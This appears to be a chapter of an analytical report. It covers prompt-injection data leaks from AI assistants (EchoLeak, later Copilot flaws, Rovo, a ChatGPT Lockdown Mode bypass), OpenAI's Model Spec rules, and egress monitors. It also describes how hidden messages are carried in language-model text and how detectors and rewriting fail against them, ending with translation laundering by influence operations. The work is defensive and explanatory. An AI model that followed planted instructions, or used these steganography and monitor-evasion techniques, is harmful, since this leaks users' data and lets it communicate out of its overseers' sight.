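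Privacy is much less of an obstacle here, because the user connected the inbox so that the model could read it. The model can also check with the user whether they meant an odd request. The user has no reason to lie, whereas someone running a relay would just say yes.

Refusing also achieves more here than it does against an intruder using a service as a command channel, who can move to another online service. The sender of the EchoLeak email needed Copilot specifically, because it had access to the victim's files. If Copilot ignored the planted instructions, the sender got nothing, and the user still got an answer to the original question. Closing the account worked well against SesameOp, but here it would only have hurt the victim.

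An assistant that ignored every instruction in an email would still frustrate its user. Suppose a hotel emails to ask for a guest's arrival time and passport number, and the guest tells the assistant to deal with it. The guest wants the assistant to act on the hotel's request, and may lose the booking if the assistant is cautious and leaves out the passport number. But a harmful request can look like this one, so the assistant may have to check with its user before sending anything.

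### OpenAI's rules for untrusted text and web addresses

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses both the instructions coming in and the data going out. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's fixed rules, then its adjustable ones, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and anything the model fetches with a tool have no authority by default. The model should treat instructions found there as information about what the text contains.

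A user can give such text some authority, as the hotel guest did. In those cases, OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user about any that may be intended but could do serious damage. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and wants a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email and send any matches to a stranger. The model should write the summary, mention the odd instruction, and send nothing unless the user confirms.

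The rule on outgoing data counts a web request that contains sensitive user data as a side effect, along with sending emails and deleting files. Models should keep side effects to a minimum. In the Spec's example, a user asks whether they qualify for the earned income tax credit, an American benefit for people on lower incomes, and gives their income and social security number. The model searches the web and finds a page that recommends an "instant" check, which means visiting an address with both numbers written into it. Opening that address sends the social security number to the site's owner, even if the model then decides that the site looks dubious and never mentions it. OpenAI wants the model to keep looking for a better source and direct the user to the tax authority.

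The 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec largely keeps the previous order of authority, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new texts. It lists manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk and adds several pages on using stored context, including a warning against giving away private information. But OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the root level, where nobody can override it, to the user level, where a user or developer can override it explicitly.

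Mowshowitz regrets the move. It shouldn't help the sender of a malicious email, because an email still has no authority to override anything. It could matter where a developer's interests differ from users' interests, since the developer can now switch off a protection that used to be fixed. Letting users switch it off has some merit, because people sometimes want to send their own details to a website.

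These rules are aims for training. In the new edition, OpenAI again admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

### Relying on the model's judgement

A model can fail to recognize planted instructions because instructions and information both reach it as text. OpenAI recommends that developers mark off outside material in a special format, and warns that without this it can be extremely difficult for a model to tell planted instructions from the developer's own. Even with the marking, the model would have to make this distinction correctly every time to need no other defence.

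Current models come close in tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for that model. It scored 99.99% against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% against instructions planted in outside content, the type of attack used in EchoLeak.

If 97.13% is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 29 in every thousand succeeded. An attacker can send many emails, and if each had the same independent chance of success, 24 would give an even chance that at least one worked, and a hundred would give a chance of about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists an email once will probably resist a near copy. The test attacks may also have been better or worse than what criminals send. Still, even a failure rate this low is uncomfortable in an assistant that reads a company's email all day.

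Test scores also become less informative as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained another model, GPT-Red, to generate attacks, and used the results to find weaknesses before release. This gives the defending model harder practice, though a new attack from outside may still differ from anything GPT-Red generated.

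A provider can add a second, separate check before an agent acts, as OpenAI does with its "dots", agents that run continuously and work across the apps a user connects. Having to get past two checks makes an attack harder, but imperfect checks can all fail at once, as Copilot's filters did.

### Limiting where the data can go

Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft. An email assistant needs access to private data to do its job, and its inbox will always contain text from strangers, so its ability to send data out is the easiest to restrict. That restriction still holds when the model has been fooled.

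EchoLeak got around a list of trusted sites, which is the obvious restriction. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why such lists often fail. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. A strict list also blocks so many harmless pages that people get used to clicking through the warnings.

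OpenAI checks the whole address instead. It keeps an index of public web addresses found by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may automatically load an address in the index. An address newly made up to hold a user's social security number should not be in the index, so ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

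This is a clever test because OpenAI doesn't have to decide which data is private or whether a site is honest. The test uses only the address and an index, so nobody has to read the conversation. But people who use new or unlisted pages, such as a shared document with its own private link, will see more warnings.

The check works only if the user wants to stop the leak. In the cat-site test, the warning would have gone to the malware, which an attacker could have programmed to accept it. A victim of prompt injection at least has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

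Even when every address is public, an observer may learn something from which pages the assistant visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or preventing repeat visits within a session. Either would reduce this leak but not stop it.

The larger weakness is that an assistant has many ways to contact the outside world, and a restriction may not cover them all. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that researchers had got chat data out of ChatGPT despite its Lockdown Mode, a setting meant to restrict such leaks. OpenAI has since closed the gap, which was in the feature that previews web pages inside a chat. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a similar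 failure in Rovo, the assistant built into Atlassian's office software. Customers could restrict Rovo's web searches across their organisation, but a planted instruction could still get data out.

### Inspecting everything that leaves

A leak can also go to a permitted destination in a message that looks ordinary. In May, Metere (2026) proposed a monitor for this case in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. The design assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and knows how the monitor works. Every outgoing text has to pass through one checkpoint.

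The checkpoint looks for passwords and data already labelled as sensitive, and blocks them. It then changes the message to destroy anything hidden in its layout or wording, first by tidying the characters and later by having a language model rephrase the text. Finally, it gives each destination an allowance for suspicious content that refills at a fixed rate. Once a sender has used up the allowance, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

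The monitor mostly destroys possible hidden messages without first checking whether they exist, which avoids the uncertainty of detecting hidden text. It likewise alters pictures and sound slightly, unless they carry a digital signature from a trusted program.

Metere accepts that no monitor can stop all leakage, since an agent can convey one bit, a yes or a no, just by sending a message or staying silent. Metere instead aims to slow the leak enough that stealing a password or a customer record is no longer practical.

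To measure the leak, Metere wrote fifteen programs that hid bits in text, images or sound, with decoders that tried to recover them after the monitor had done its work. The measure was mutual information, which is how much the recovered bits reveal about the hidden ones. For an even mix of ones and zeros, and a decoder that gets each bit right with probability *p*, it comes to

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

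bits of information for each hidden bit. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. A decoder that is right three-quarters of the time scores only about 0.19. Short tests tend to overstate the leak, because a guessing decoder will rarely be right exactly half the time, so Metere applied a standard statistical correction.

The score fell to zero for every hiding method that the monitor could destroy. One method, which used the overall brightness of images, partly survived because removing it would have ruined the pictures. Metere gives an upper limit on the leak from that method. These are good results against fifteen known methods, but they don't limit how much another method might leak.

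Rephrasing also keeps the meaning of a message, so it doesn't help when the meaning is the secret. If a fooled agent sends an approved address the news that the company plans to close its Leeds office, the monitor will pass it on in slightly different words unless something has labelled it as sensitive. Rephrasing would have helped against EchoLeak only if it covered Copilot's answers to its own user, because the leak happened when the user's program displayed one of those answers.

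The monitor is also the most intrusive of the three defences. It must process every outgoing message, which raises the same privacy objections as message scanning, though a company could run it on its own machines. Automatic rephrasing would be acceptable in a routine status update but not in a contract or a quotation. A company might reasonably use the full monitor for an agent that handles passwords or medical records, and rely on address checks for most others.

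### Repeated leaks in 2026

Copilot has continued to leak data in new ways since Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw that exposed company files and login codes. In August, the security company Varonis described another, CoSnitch, which used malicious links and tampered with what Copilot remembered between conversations. Microsoft fixed it on its servers too, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more zero-click methods, together called ReLeak. Each fix closes a particular route, but Copilot still combines private files with text from strangers.

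The strangers can also be legitimate companies. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese hosting company, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, but they used the same technique as the people it wanted to catch. The company said in December that it would stop. An agent that followed OpenAI's rule would have treated the request as text without authority, without having to judge Alibaba Cloud's motives.

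## Hidden messages in machine-written text and the attempt to catch them

EchoLeak sent data out in the web address of an image, where a suspicious investigator could have read it. A steganographic channel gives an investigator much less to start from, because the message is hidden in a recipe or product review that reads like any other. A provider that wants to refuse this kind of use must therefore detect it first.

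### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem of hidden messages with a story about two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through trustees who work for the warden, and the warden reads every letter. He allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered letter. He won't pass on anything he can't read, so the prisoners need letters that look innocent to him but mean something else to them.

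*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still introduces the subject with this story. It reviews 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 of detecting them. Most of the newer hiding methods can run on large language models, but only five of the detectors can.

The prisoners need an arrangement that the warden doesn't know about, such as a secret key or an agreed meaning for a word. The teenager with the birthday greeting had one too, and a parent was the warden. When an AI service writes the text, the warden may be the provider, or an employer or government that reads the text later.

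### One bit in a choice between two words

When "big" and "large" are equally likely to be the next word in a language model's text, the program normally picks one at random. A sender who controls the program can instead use the choice to encode one bit of a hidden message, with "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Ten such choices can spell two letters of the alphabet or identify one of 1,024 messages that the sender and recipient agreed on beforehand.

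A warden who reads "large" learns nothing, because the coin would have produced it half the time. But the message also has to look like coin tosses, since a long run of zeros would fill the letter with "big". Senders can encrypt the message first to make its bits look random.

Few choices in real text are so evenly balanced. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*, measured how much hidden data could fit in text from Llama 2, an open model small enough for an ordinary user to run. At about 40% of the points where the model had to choose a word or part of a word, their settings left only one candidate. At the other points, they sorted the candidates into groups of nearly equal total probability and used the groups like the two sides of the coin. The text carried about one hidden bit per word on average.

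Gaure and colleagues then tested whether an observer who knew the exact model and settings could detect a bias in the choices. With about a million choices to examine, the bias faded only when they hid less than half a bit per choice, and even then a slight trace remained. A real observer would rarely know so much about the sender's software, so they consider the chance of detection low.

### A text inside another of the same length

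At one bit per word, hiding a short paragraph takes a very long letter. The method in Norelli and Bronstein's *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) avoids this problem. Their examples include an attack on Julius Caesar's rule hidden in a recipe for roast boar with mint sauce, and the same attack hidden in a speech praising him.

The method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each word of the secret text is, then has the model write about something else with the same pattern of predictable and surprising words. A recipient with the same model and a secret key can recover the original from the new text. An open model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, is good enough, and a laptop can hide or recover a paragraph in seconds.

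To check whether the disguised texts looked natural, Norelli and Bronstein hid each of three Reddit texts in a hundred different ways. They compared the results with 1,000 genuine Reddit posts and comments of the same length. By the model's estimate, all the disguised texts were about as plausible as genuine ones.

The disguised texts were still, on average, less plausible than the texts they hid. After the words "Gaius Julius", a good model gives "Caesar" a probability of over 95%, and ordinary machine-written text nearly always continues that way. A disguised text has to follow the pattern of the hidden text, in which the model's first guess may be right only about 40% of the time, so it will often put something odd after "Gaius Julius". A program that has both texts can therefore usually tell which is the original, but the warden normally has only the disguised one.

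The method turns a random string such as a password into nonsense, and it works only if the two people's computers calculate exactly the same probabilities, which different graphics chips may not do. However, a sender under pressure can hand over a false key that turns the recipe into a different, harmless message, so an investigator who has both the text and a key may still not know what the sender wrote.

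### The limit on any detector

Norelli and Bronstein do not formally claim that their method is undetectable, because such a claim assumes that someone can state exactly how plausible every possible text is. The theory is still useful because it shows what a detector could achieve under the best conditions.

Christian Cachin, another cryptographer, supplied the usual measure in 1998, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates it. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary text reads x, and Q(x) the probability that a text with a hidden message does. The relative entropy between the two is

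D = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum taken over all possible texts. D is zero if the two kinds of text have exactly the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure if D is zero.

D limits how well any detector can do. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use the argument for radio signals, and it works the same way for text. A detector flags some texts and passes the rest. Call the flagged set A. The false alarm rate α is P(A), the share of ordinary texts that fall in the set. The miss rate β is 1 − Q(A), the share of message-bearing texts that fall outside it. Together they come to

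α + β = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)]

The best detector flags the set that makes the difference in the brackets as large as possible. That largest difference is the total variation distance V, so no detector can bring α + β below 1 − V. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, puts V at no more than √(D/2). It follows that

α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, the square root is 0.1 and the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. A warden who accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary letters will then miss at least 89% of those with hidden messages. If D is zero, the rates add up to at least 1, so the warden can do no better than flagging letters at random without reading them. Flagging a random 30%, for example, gives 30% false alarms and 70% misses.

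A careless sender is easier to catch. Suppose people normally write "big" 90% of the time and "large" 10%, but the sender uses each half the time. D is then about 0.37, and the error rates must add up to at least 0.57. If the warden can check only that one word, the best policy is to flag every "large". This wrongly flags 10% of ordinary letters and misses half of those with hidden messages, for a total of 0.6.

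The warden can do better by keeping the letters. If the letters are independent, their values of D add up. Fifty letters at 0.02 each give a total of 1, which lowers the minimum error from 0.9 to about 0.29. At a hundred letters the minimum is zero, and the formula no longer guarantees the sender any protection. A provider that keeps longer records therefore has a better chance of detecting an imperfect scheme, but it also stores more of what innocent people wrote. Longer records don't help against a perfect scheme, because D is zero for each letter and the total stays zero.

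A sender with an imperfect scheme can avoid detection by hiding less in each letter. For noisy radio channels, Bash and colleagues proved that the amount a sender can transmit undetected grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions, so a hundred times as many transmissions allow only ten times as much hidden information. A similar law applies to hiding data by altering existing files.

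Some schemes are perfectly secret, at least relative to a given model. Yan and colleagues list four that leave the model's word probabilities unchanged at every step. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) points out that one of these, iMEC, sometimes garbles part of the message and needs too much computation to be practical with a full vocabulary. Combining perfect secrecy, guaranteed recovery of the message and modest computing requirements remains an open problem.

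"Perfect" here means that the text matches what the model would ordinarily write, which may differ from what the sender would write. A prisoner who has always sent short, misspelled notes would attract attention with a page of polished prose, though this clue becomes weaker as more people let a model write their letters. Cachin's measure covers only what the warden could learn from the text, but the warden can also search the cells or persuade one prisoner to talk.

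### Who needs the hosted service

Most of these schemes require control over which of two equally likely words the program picks at each point. Chatbot users don't have that control because they receive a finished answer, though they can ask for a different tone or subject. The schemes usually also require the model's word probabilities, and *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes the earlier provably secure methods as entirely dependent on them.

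Anyone who downloads an open model gets both. Gaure and colleagues used only public models, and Norelli and Bronstein's demonstration ran on a laptop. The recipient decodes the message on another private computer, so OpenAI or Anthropic may never receive the text. If one of them refused all such use, most people with these tools would not have to change anything.

A few people might prefer a hosted service, such as someone whose only computer is a cheap phone. Since 2024, researchers have published methods in which the sender uses a model only through a company's programming interface, without seeing the model's probabilities. The provider could look for the unusual pattern of requests that such a method may need, but the sender could then borrow a better computer and run a model on it.

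Simple codes don't require AI. The teenager who wanted a song in a birthday greeting could have written the greeting alone. A model that refused to mention songs in greetings wouldn't prevent the party, and it would annoy many people.

The model is a more useful check when the user says what the hidden message is for. Someone may ask for an anniversary poem in which the first letters of the lines spell a partner's name, which is a hidden message but harmless as a present. If the user says instead that the poem must get stolen client names past an employer's filter, the model has good grounds to refuse. A user who doesn't state the purpose will get the poem, and most such users should.

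The hosted service does matter to one group, people who tamper with its answers. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) describe two ways this could happen. An outsider with a copy of the model might intercept answers on their way to the reader, or someone might compromise the part of the service that picks the words. In the second case, the company would be sending out the hidden messages under its own name, so it would have good reason to look for them.

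### A test of detection and rewriting

Dimgba and Williams built a test system, StegoGuard-LM, to find out how well a company could protect its outgoing text. They had two small open models, Qwen and Mistral, write 160 ordinary answers to conversational and technical questions. They then tried three ways of hiding a message in each answer: steering the model's choice of words as it wrote, swapping words for synonyms afterwards, and adding invisible characters. They succeeded 423 times, which gave them 583 texts including the originals.

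The main comparison uses the 104 answers for which all three methods worked. The defence had access only to the question and the answer. A detector scored each answer for signs such as improbable wording, and another small model rephrased the flagged answers. A separate filter removed invisible characters. Dimgba and Williams ran the detector at a strict setting, meant to keep false alarms to about 1%, and at a more sensitive one. They also treated every answer without using the detector.

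| Out of 104 in each row | Every answer treated | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages stopped: steered word choice | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Messages stopped: synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Messages stopped: invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting almost always destroyed a synonym message, but the strict detector missed 103 of 104 such messages, so the rewriter never acted on them. A better rewriter would not have prevented those failures. The detector also flagged 1 of 104 clean answers, so its two error rates add up to exactly 1, which is no better than flagging answers at random.

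The sensitive setting did better than chance, but it rewrote a third of the honest answers to do so. If every surviving message counts as a miss, its miss and false-alarm rates on synonyms add up to about 0.64, compared with 1 for chance.

This weakness didn't show in the detector's overall score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.90 for the three kinds of message together but only 0.73 for synonyms. The invisible characters, which a simple filter catches every time, raised the overall score. A company that looked only at that score could easily think it was well protected.

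The synonym messages were also tiny, at one to four bits per answer, which is less than it takes to specify a single letter of the alphabet. Four bits can pick out one of sixteen orders that two people have agreed on in advance. That might be enough for a spy, but copying out a customer database this way would take unreasonably long.

Dimgba and Williams also gave an attacker four attempts at each of 48 answers. An attacker who changed methods after each failure got 12 messages through in the last round, against 6 for one who always repeated the first attempt. The difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. One would still expect it, since a sensible attacker switches to whichever method the detector handles worst. Varying how the rewriter rephrased the text gave no clear benefit.

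The test was small and artificial. Three-quarters of the texts in the main comparison had hidden messages, far more than any real service would see. The answers were short, and the messages came from three fairly simple methods. Dimgba and Williams did not test any of the perfect schemes, against which a detector that reads only the text should do no better than guessing. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to a commercial service, but the difference between 103 and 1 is large enough to show how badly a good rewriter can fail when it runs only on texts that a weak detector flags.

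### False alarms at a provider's scale

A false alarm rate of 1% does little harm among 104 answers. At a large provider, the same rate would apply to an enormous number of conversations, nearly all of them innocent. The figures that follow are hypothetical, but they aren't biased against the detector.

Suppose a provider checks 100 million conversations, 100 of which contain hidden messages. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 90 correct flags and 999,999 false ones, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct.

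Catching all 100 messages would add ten correct flags but leave the million false ones. For even half the flags to be correct, the provider would need a false alarm rate below one in a million. Dimgba and Williams cite Stefan Axelsson's 2000 work on the same problem in alarms for computer break-ins.

This imaginary detector is also better than theory allows against a careful sender. Its error rates add up to 0.11, which is possible only if D is at least 1.58. A detector with 1% false alarms could catch at most 11% of messages with a D of 0.02, which would give the provider at most 11 correct flags among the million.

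Human reviewers would be little help in checking the flags. Reviewing a million of them at five minutes each would take about forty people a year. A reviewer who reads a suspected phishing email can usually tell what it is, but one who opens a flagged conversation sees only ordinary text, such as a recipe for roast boar. The customer is in an even worse position, because nobody can prove that a recipe contains no secret message, so closing accounts on this evidence would be indefensible.

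The same detector becomes useful when investigators already suspect a particular group. If they have 1,000 conversations from a group suspected of leaking documents, and 100 contain hidden messages, the detector again raises 90 correct flags but only 9 false ones. The improvement comes from the evidence that led investigators to the group, perhaps a witness or a seized phone.

A provider might try to get a similar improvement by waiting until an account has several flags, but false alarms probably don't occur at random. Someone who writes poetry, or who writes in a second language, may use improbable words every time and be flagged repeatedly. If false alarms were random, only one innocent account in a million would have three out of three conversations flagged. The provider would also have to keep a record of flags against millions of customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

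### Rewriting every answer

Wartime censors knew they couldn't find every code, so they altered messages that looked harmless. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, the recipient replied, "Is father dead or deceased?"

A provider that rewrote every answer would not need a detector. It would accuse nobody, and no employee would have to read anything. In the StegoGuard-LM test, rewriting stopped all but one of the word-based messages. It is also easier to defend morally than a censor's rewording of private letters, because the provider would be rephrasing its own model's words.

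Rewriting text to remove hidden messages also alters text that has none. Dimgba and Williams scored the rewritten clean answers for similarity to the originals, with 1 meaning no change. The average was about 0.96 and the lowest about 0.90. They warn that such a score can't establish whether the facts are still right or whether computer code still works. No human readers checked the results, and the model that did the rewriting also did the scoring. Even a small change may be serious in medical advice, for example if "up to two tablets" becomes "two tablets".

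Rewriting would also spoil a sonnet and might break a program. The provider could exempt such text, but a sender would then hide messages in the exempt kinds of text.

Rewriting can also fail to remove the message. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) presents two schemes designed to survive it. With the first, the recipient could usually recover about 90% or more of the message after changes to as much as a fifth of the text. The second hides the message in the meaning of the sentences rather than their exact words, and it survived changes to as much as half the text. Hiding one character's worth of data with the second scheme cost less than a cent on average. Even a simple code can survive rewriting, since a faithful rewrite of the birthday greeting would still mention the song.

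A provider can rewrite only the text its own service produces. A recipe written by an open model on someone's laptop would reach its reader unchanged unless the email company or social network carrying it rewrote it, and few people would accept such a company rewriting their messages.

Rewriting every answer therefore seems hard to justify for a public chatbot. All users would get altered text and pay for a second model run, while most people who are good at hiding messages would be using another tool. Rewriting is easier to justify for a company's own AI agents, the setting Metere's monitor was built for, because the company owns the messages it alters.

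### Hidden text against censorship

Much of this research aims to help people communicate under repressive governments, and providers should hesitate to obstruct that. Yan and colleagues note that such governments can identify and block encrypted traffic. In some countries, people who send encrypted messages may also face punishment, and Perry and colleagues call hidden text "a critical lifeline" for them.

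One scenario in the research on hidden messages is a dictatorship that makes everyone use official encryption and keeps a copy of every key. The state could then read every encrypted letter, but two citizens with a secret of their own could still hide a private message in a letter that the state reads and finds dull. Perry and colleagues treat rewriting as the censor's countermeasure, so they made their schemes resistant to it. Norelli and Bronstein suggest that people could disguise criticism of a government as praise and publish it on a censored platform. Gaure and colleagues, whose first author works at the Norwegian National Security Authority, also cite resistance to censorship as a reason to study these channels.

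Yan and colleagues are warier of hidden text. They accept that it can protect privacy and trace copyright, but they count evading "legal censorship" as misuse and call for effective regulation. But censorship is usually legal in the country that practises it. A provider with customers worldwide would have to decide which governments' bans to help enforce, much as cloud companies had to when people used their networks to get round censorship.

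A detector can't make that decision for the provider. It looks for signs of a hidden message but can't read it, so it would flag a journalist's source and a foreign spy alike. The provider would hold a list of people who appeared to be hiding something, and a government could demand it. In the hypothetical example above, that list would contain about a million innocent people.

The guilty people on it would tend to be the least skilled. An intelligence service can hire specialists who keep D close to zero, but a frightened student may depend on an old program that someone passed on, especially since Yan and colleagues say the field still lacks ready-to-use software. A provider that searched everyone's text for hidden messages would therefore probably catch the student sooner than the intelligence service.

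Criminals benefit from the same protection when providers leave hidden text alone, and some will do serious harm with messages that no provider could have found. But a general search would prevent very little of this harm, since the most capable senders can avoid both the detector and the service. A provider can still act without searching everyone's text when a user states a harmful purpose, or when a victim or investigator brings it outside evidence, as Microsoft did with SesameOp.

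## Translating and rewriting text for an undisclosed third party

When someone launders a text, anyone can read the result, and the only secret is who wrote it or who wanted it written. Chatbots are well suited to this because people constantly ask them to translate and rewrite things, often for somebody else and usually without saying who that is.

A scam operation's translation requests can be ordinary. OpenAI's February 2026 report on accounts it had banned, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a romance scam very likely run from Cambodia. The scam's staff used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A hotel with a Chinese manager and Indonesian cleaners would ask for the same thing.

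### OpenAI's rule on transforming a user's text

OpenAI trains its models not to write certain kinds of text, but its October 2025 Model Spec makes an exception for text that the user has pasted in or uploaded (OpenAI, 2025). The model should translate, paraphrase, summarise, reformat or correct the grammar of such text, even if it would have refused to write it. For instance, the model shouldn't look up people's private phone numbers, but if a user uploads an alumni directory, it can arrange the names and numbers in a spreadsheet.

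The exception applies to what OpenAI calls restricted content, such as private information and detailed instructions for dangerous activities, and to sensitive content, such as erotica and gore. The model may use only what the user supplied, so it can't fill in a missing step in dangerous instructions or correct a mistake in them. It also can't fetch the text from a link, and it must never transform sexual content involving minors. Calling a forbidden action a "translation" doesn't make it allowed. The other rules still apply, including one against helping with illicit behaviour.

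OpenAI's main reason for allowing translation and rewriting is that the user already has the text, so a changed version adds very little risk. Many simpler tools can translate or check spelling, and some people, such as moderators who classify unpleasant text, have to process it for good reasons. The model should assume that the user has the right to share the text.

The main reason is convincing for a poison recipe, which is about as dangerous in German as in English. It is much weaker when the danger comes from removing signs of who wrote the text. A Russian office that wants to pass for an Argentine newspaper reader already has its opinions but can't write Argentine Spanish, so the translation provides the disguise.

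Most laundering doesn't need the exception, because a comment praising Russia isn't restricted. OpenAI forbids its models to write content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group, but allows persuasion aimed at a broad audience. So a model that followed the rules exactly could translate the comment like any other text.

OpenAI published a reorganised edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz found it similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, with a new note that the model should not get round a prohibition by indirect action. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes minimising harm as taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That could count against a translation whose harmful use is obvious, but it doesn't help when the model has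 no information about where the translation is going.

### The presumption of good intent

When a request has both an innocent and a harmful reading, the 2025 edition tells the model to assume the innocent one. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list, even though a thief could pretend to own a shop. OpenAI calls the thief's use "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and leaves it to the usage policies, which let the company act against the thief's account.

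The presumption ends when a user reveals a harmful purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model calculates it. In another, the user wants the same number to buy enough explosives, and the model refuses. OpenAI considers that helping the second user would implicitly endorse the plan.

The model also must not decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intentions. A propagandist, unlike a victim of planted instructions, has no reason to answer honestly. Asking would mostly inconvenience honest people, some of whom would resent having to explain a private letter to a machine.

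OpenAI accepts that its model will often have too little context to recognise misuse of text it has transformed. The company takes on that job itself, and can block particular requests, monitor for unusual activity and respond to reports.

### One user, several voices

OpenAI's February report includes a good example of laundering, an operation the company named "Fish Food". OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users mostly wrote their requests in Russian and received text in Russian, English and Spanish. Rybar published some of it under its own name, and other text appeared on X and Telegram accounts that did not declare any connection to Rybar.

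In August 2025, the main user gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article. To a reader who followed all three, it would have looked as if three people had independently recommended the article.

On another occasion, the user got seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI therefore concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI.

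OpenAI doesn't explain what first drew its attention to these accounts. It established the laundering by finding public posts that exactly matched text ChatGPT had generated, though it couldn't confirm how the text had reached the accounts that posted it. In another investigation, OpenAI followed a lead from Meta to a user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics and sometimes pasted in edits from a manager. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute.

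OpenAI rates how far an operation has spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It put Fish Food at the top of category 3, meaning the material had reached several communities on several platforms. It saw no mainstream news outlet pick up the content. These findings don't measure how many readers changed their minds. The user had also drafted proposals for political interference in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no sign that they had been carried out.

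A smaller operation scored slightly higher on the scale by using ChatGPT to translate Russian articles defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, into Argentine Spanish. The operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but a few Argentine news sites published the articles. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of category 4, which covers material that reaches mainstream media.

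A match between ChatGPT's output and public posts is strong evidence, but OpenAI could look for one only because it had the output. Zero data retention would have made the comparison much harder. The method also doesn't work when the rewritten text is sent in a private message. Nor does a match prove deceit, since a press officer who drafts posts for six colleagues to publish would produce the same kind of match.

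### How a rewrite removes the author

People can often recognise a writer by habits that have little to do with the subject, such as punctuation, spelling, sentence length and favourite phrases. Comparing these habits is called stylometry, and it works by adding up many weak clues.

Suppose that any of 200 employees could have written the office worker's anonymous complaint. For each habit in it, let *r* be how many times more common the habit is in the worker's writing than in a typical colleague's. If the habits are independent of each other, then

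odds that the worker wrote it = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

The starting odds are 1 to 199. Ten habits with an *r* of 4 multiply them by 4¹⁰, or about a million, which raises them to roughly 5,000 to 1, enough for the manager to identify the author. Real habits overlap, so the true odds are lower, but a handful of independent habits is enough to put somebody under suspicion.

A chatbot replaces most of these habits with its own. If only two remain, they multiply the starting odds by 16, and the probability that the worker wrote the complaint falls to about 7%. The worker is still more likely than any one colleague to have written it, but hardly anyone would act on a probability that low.

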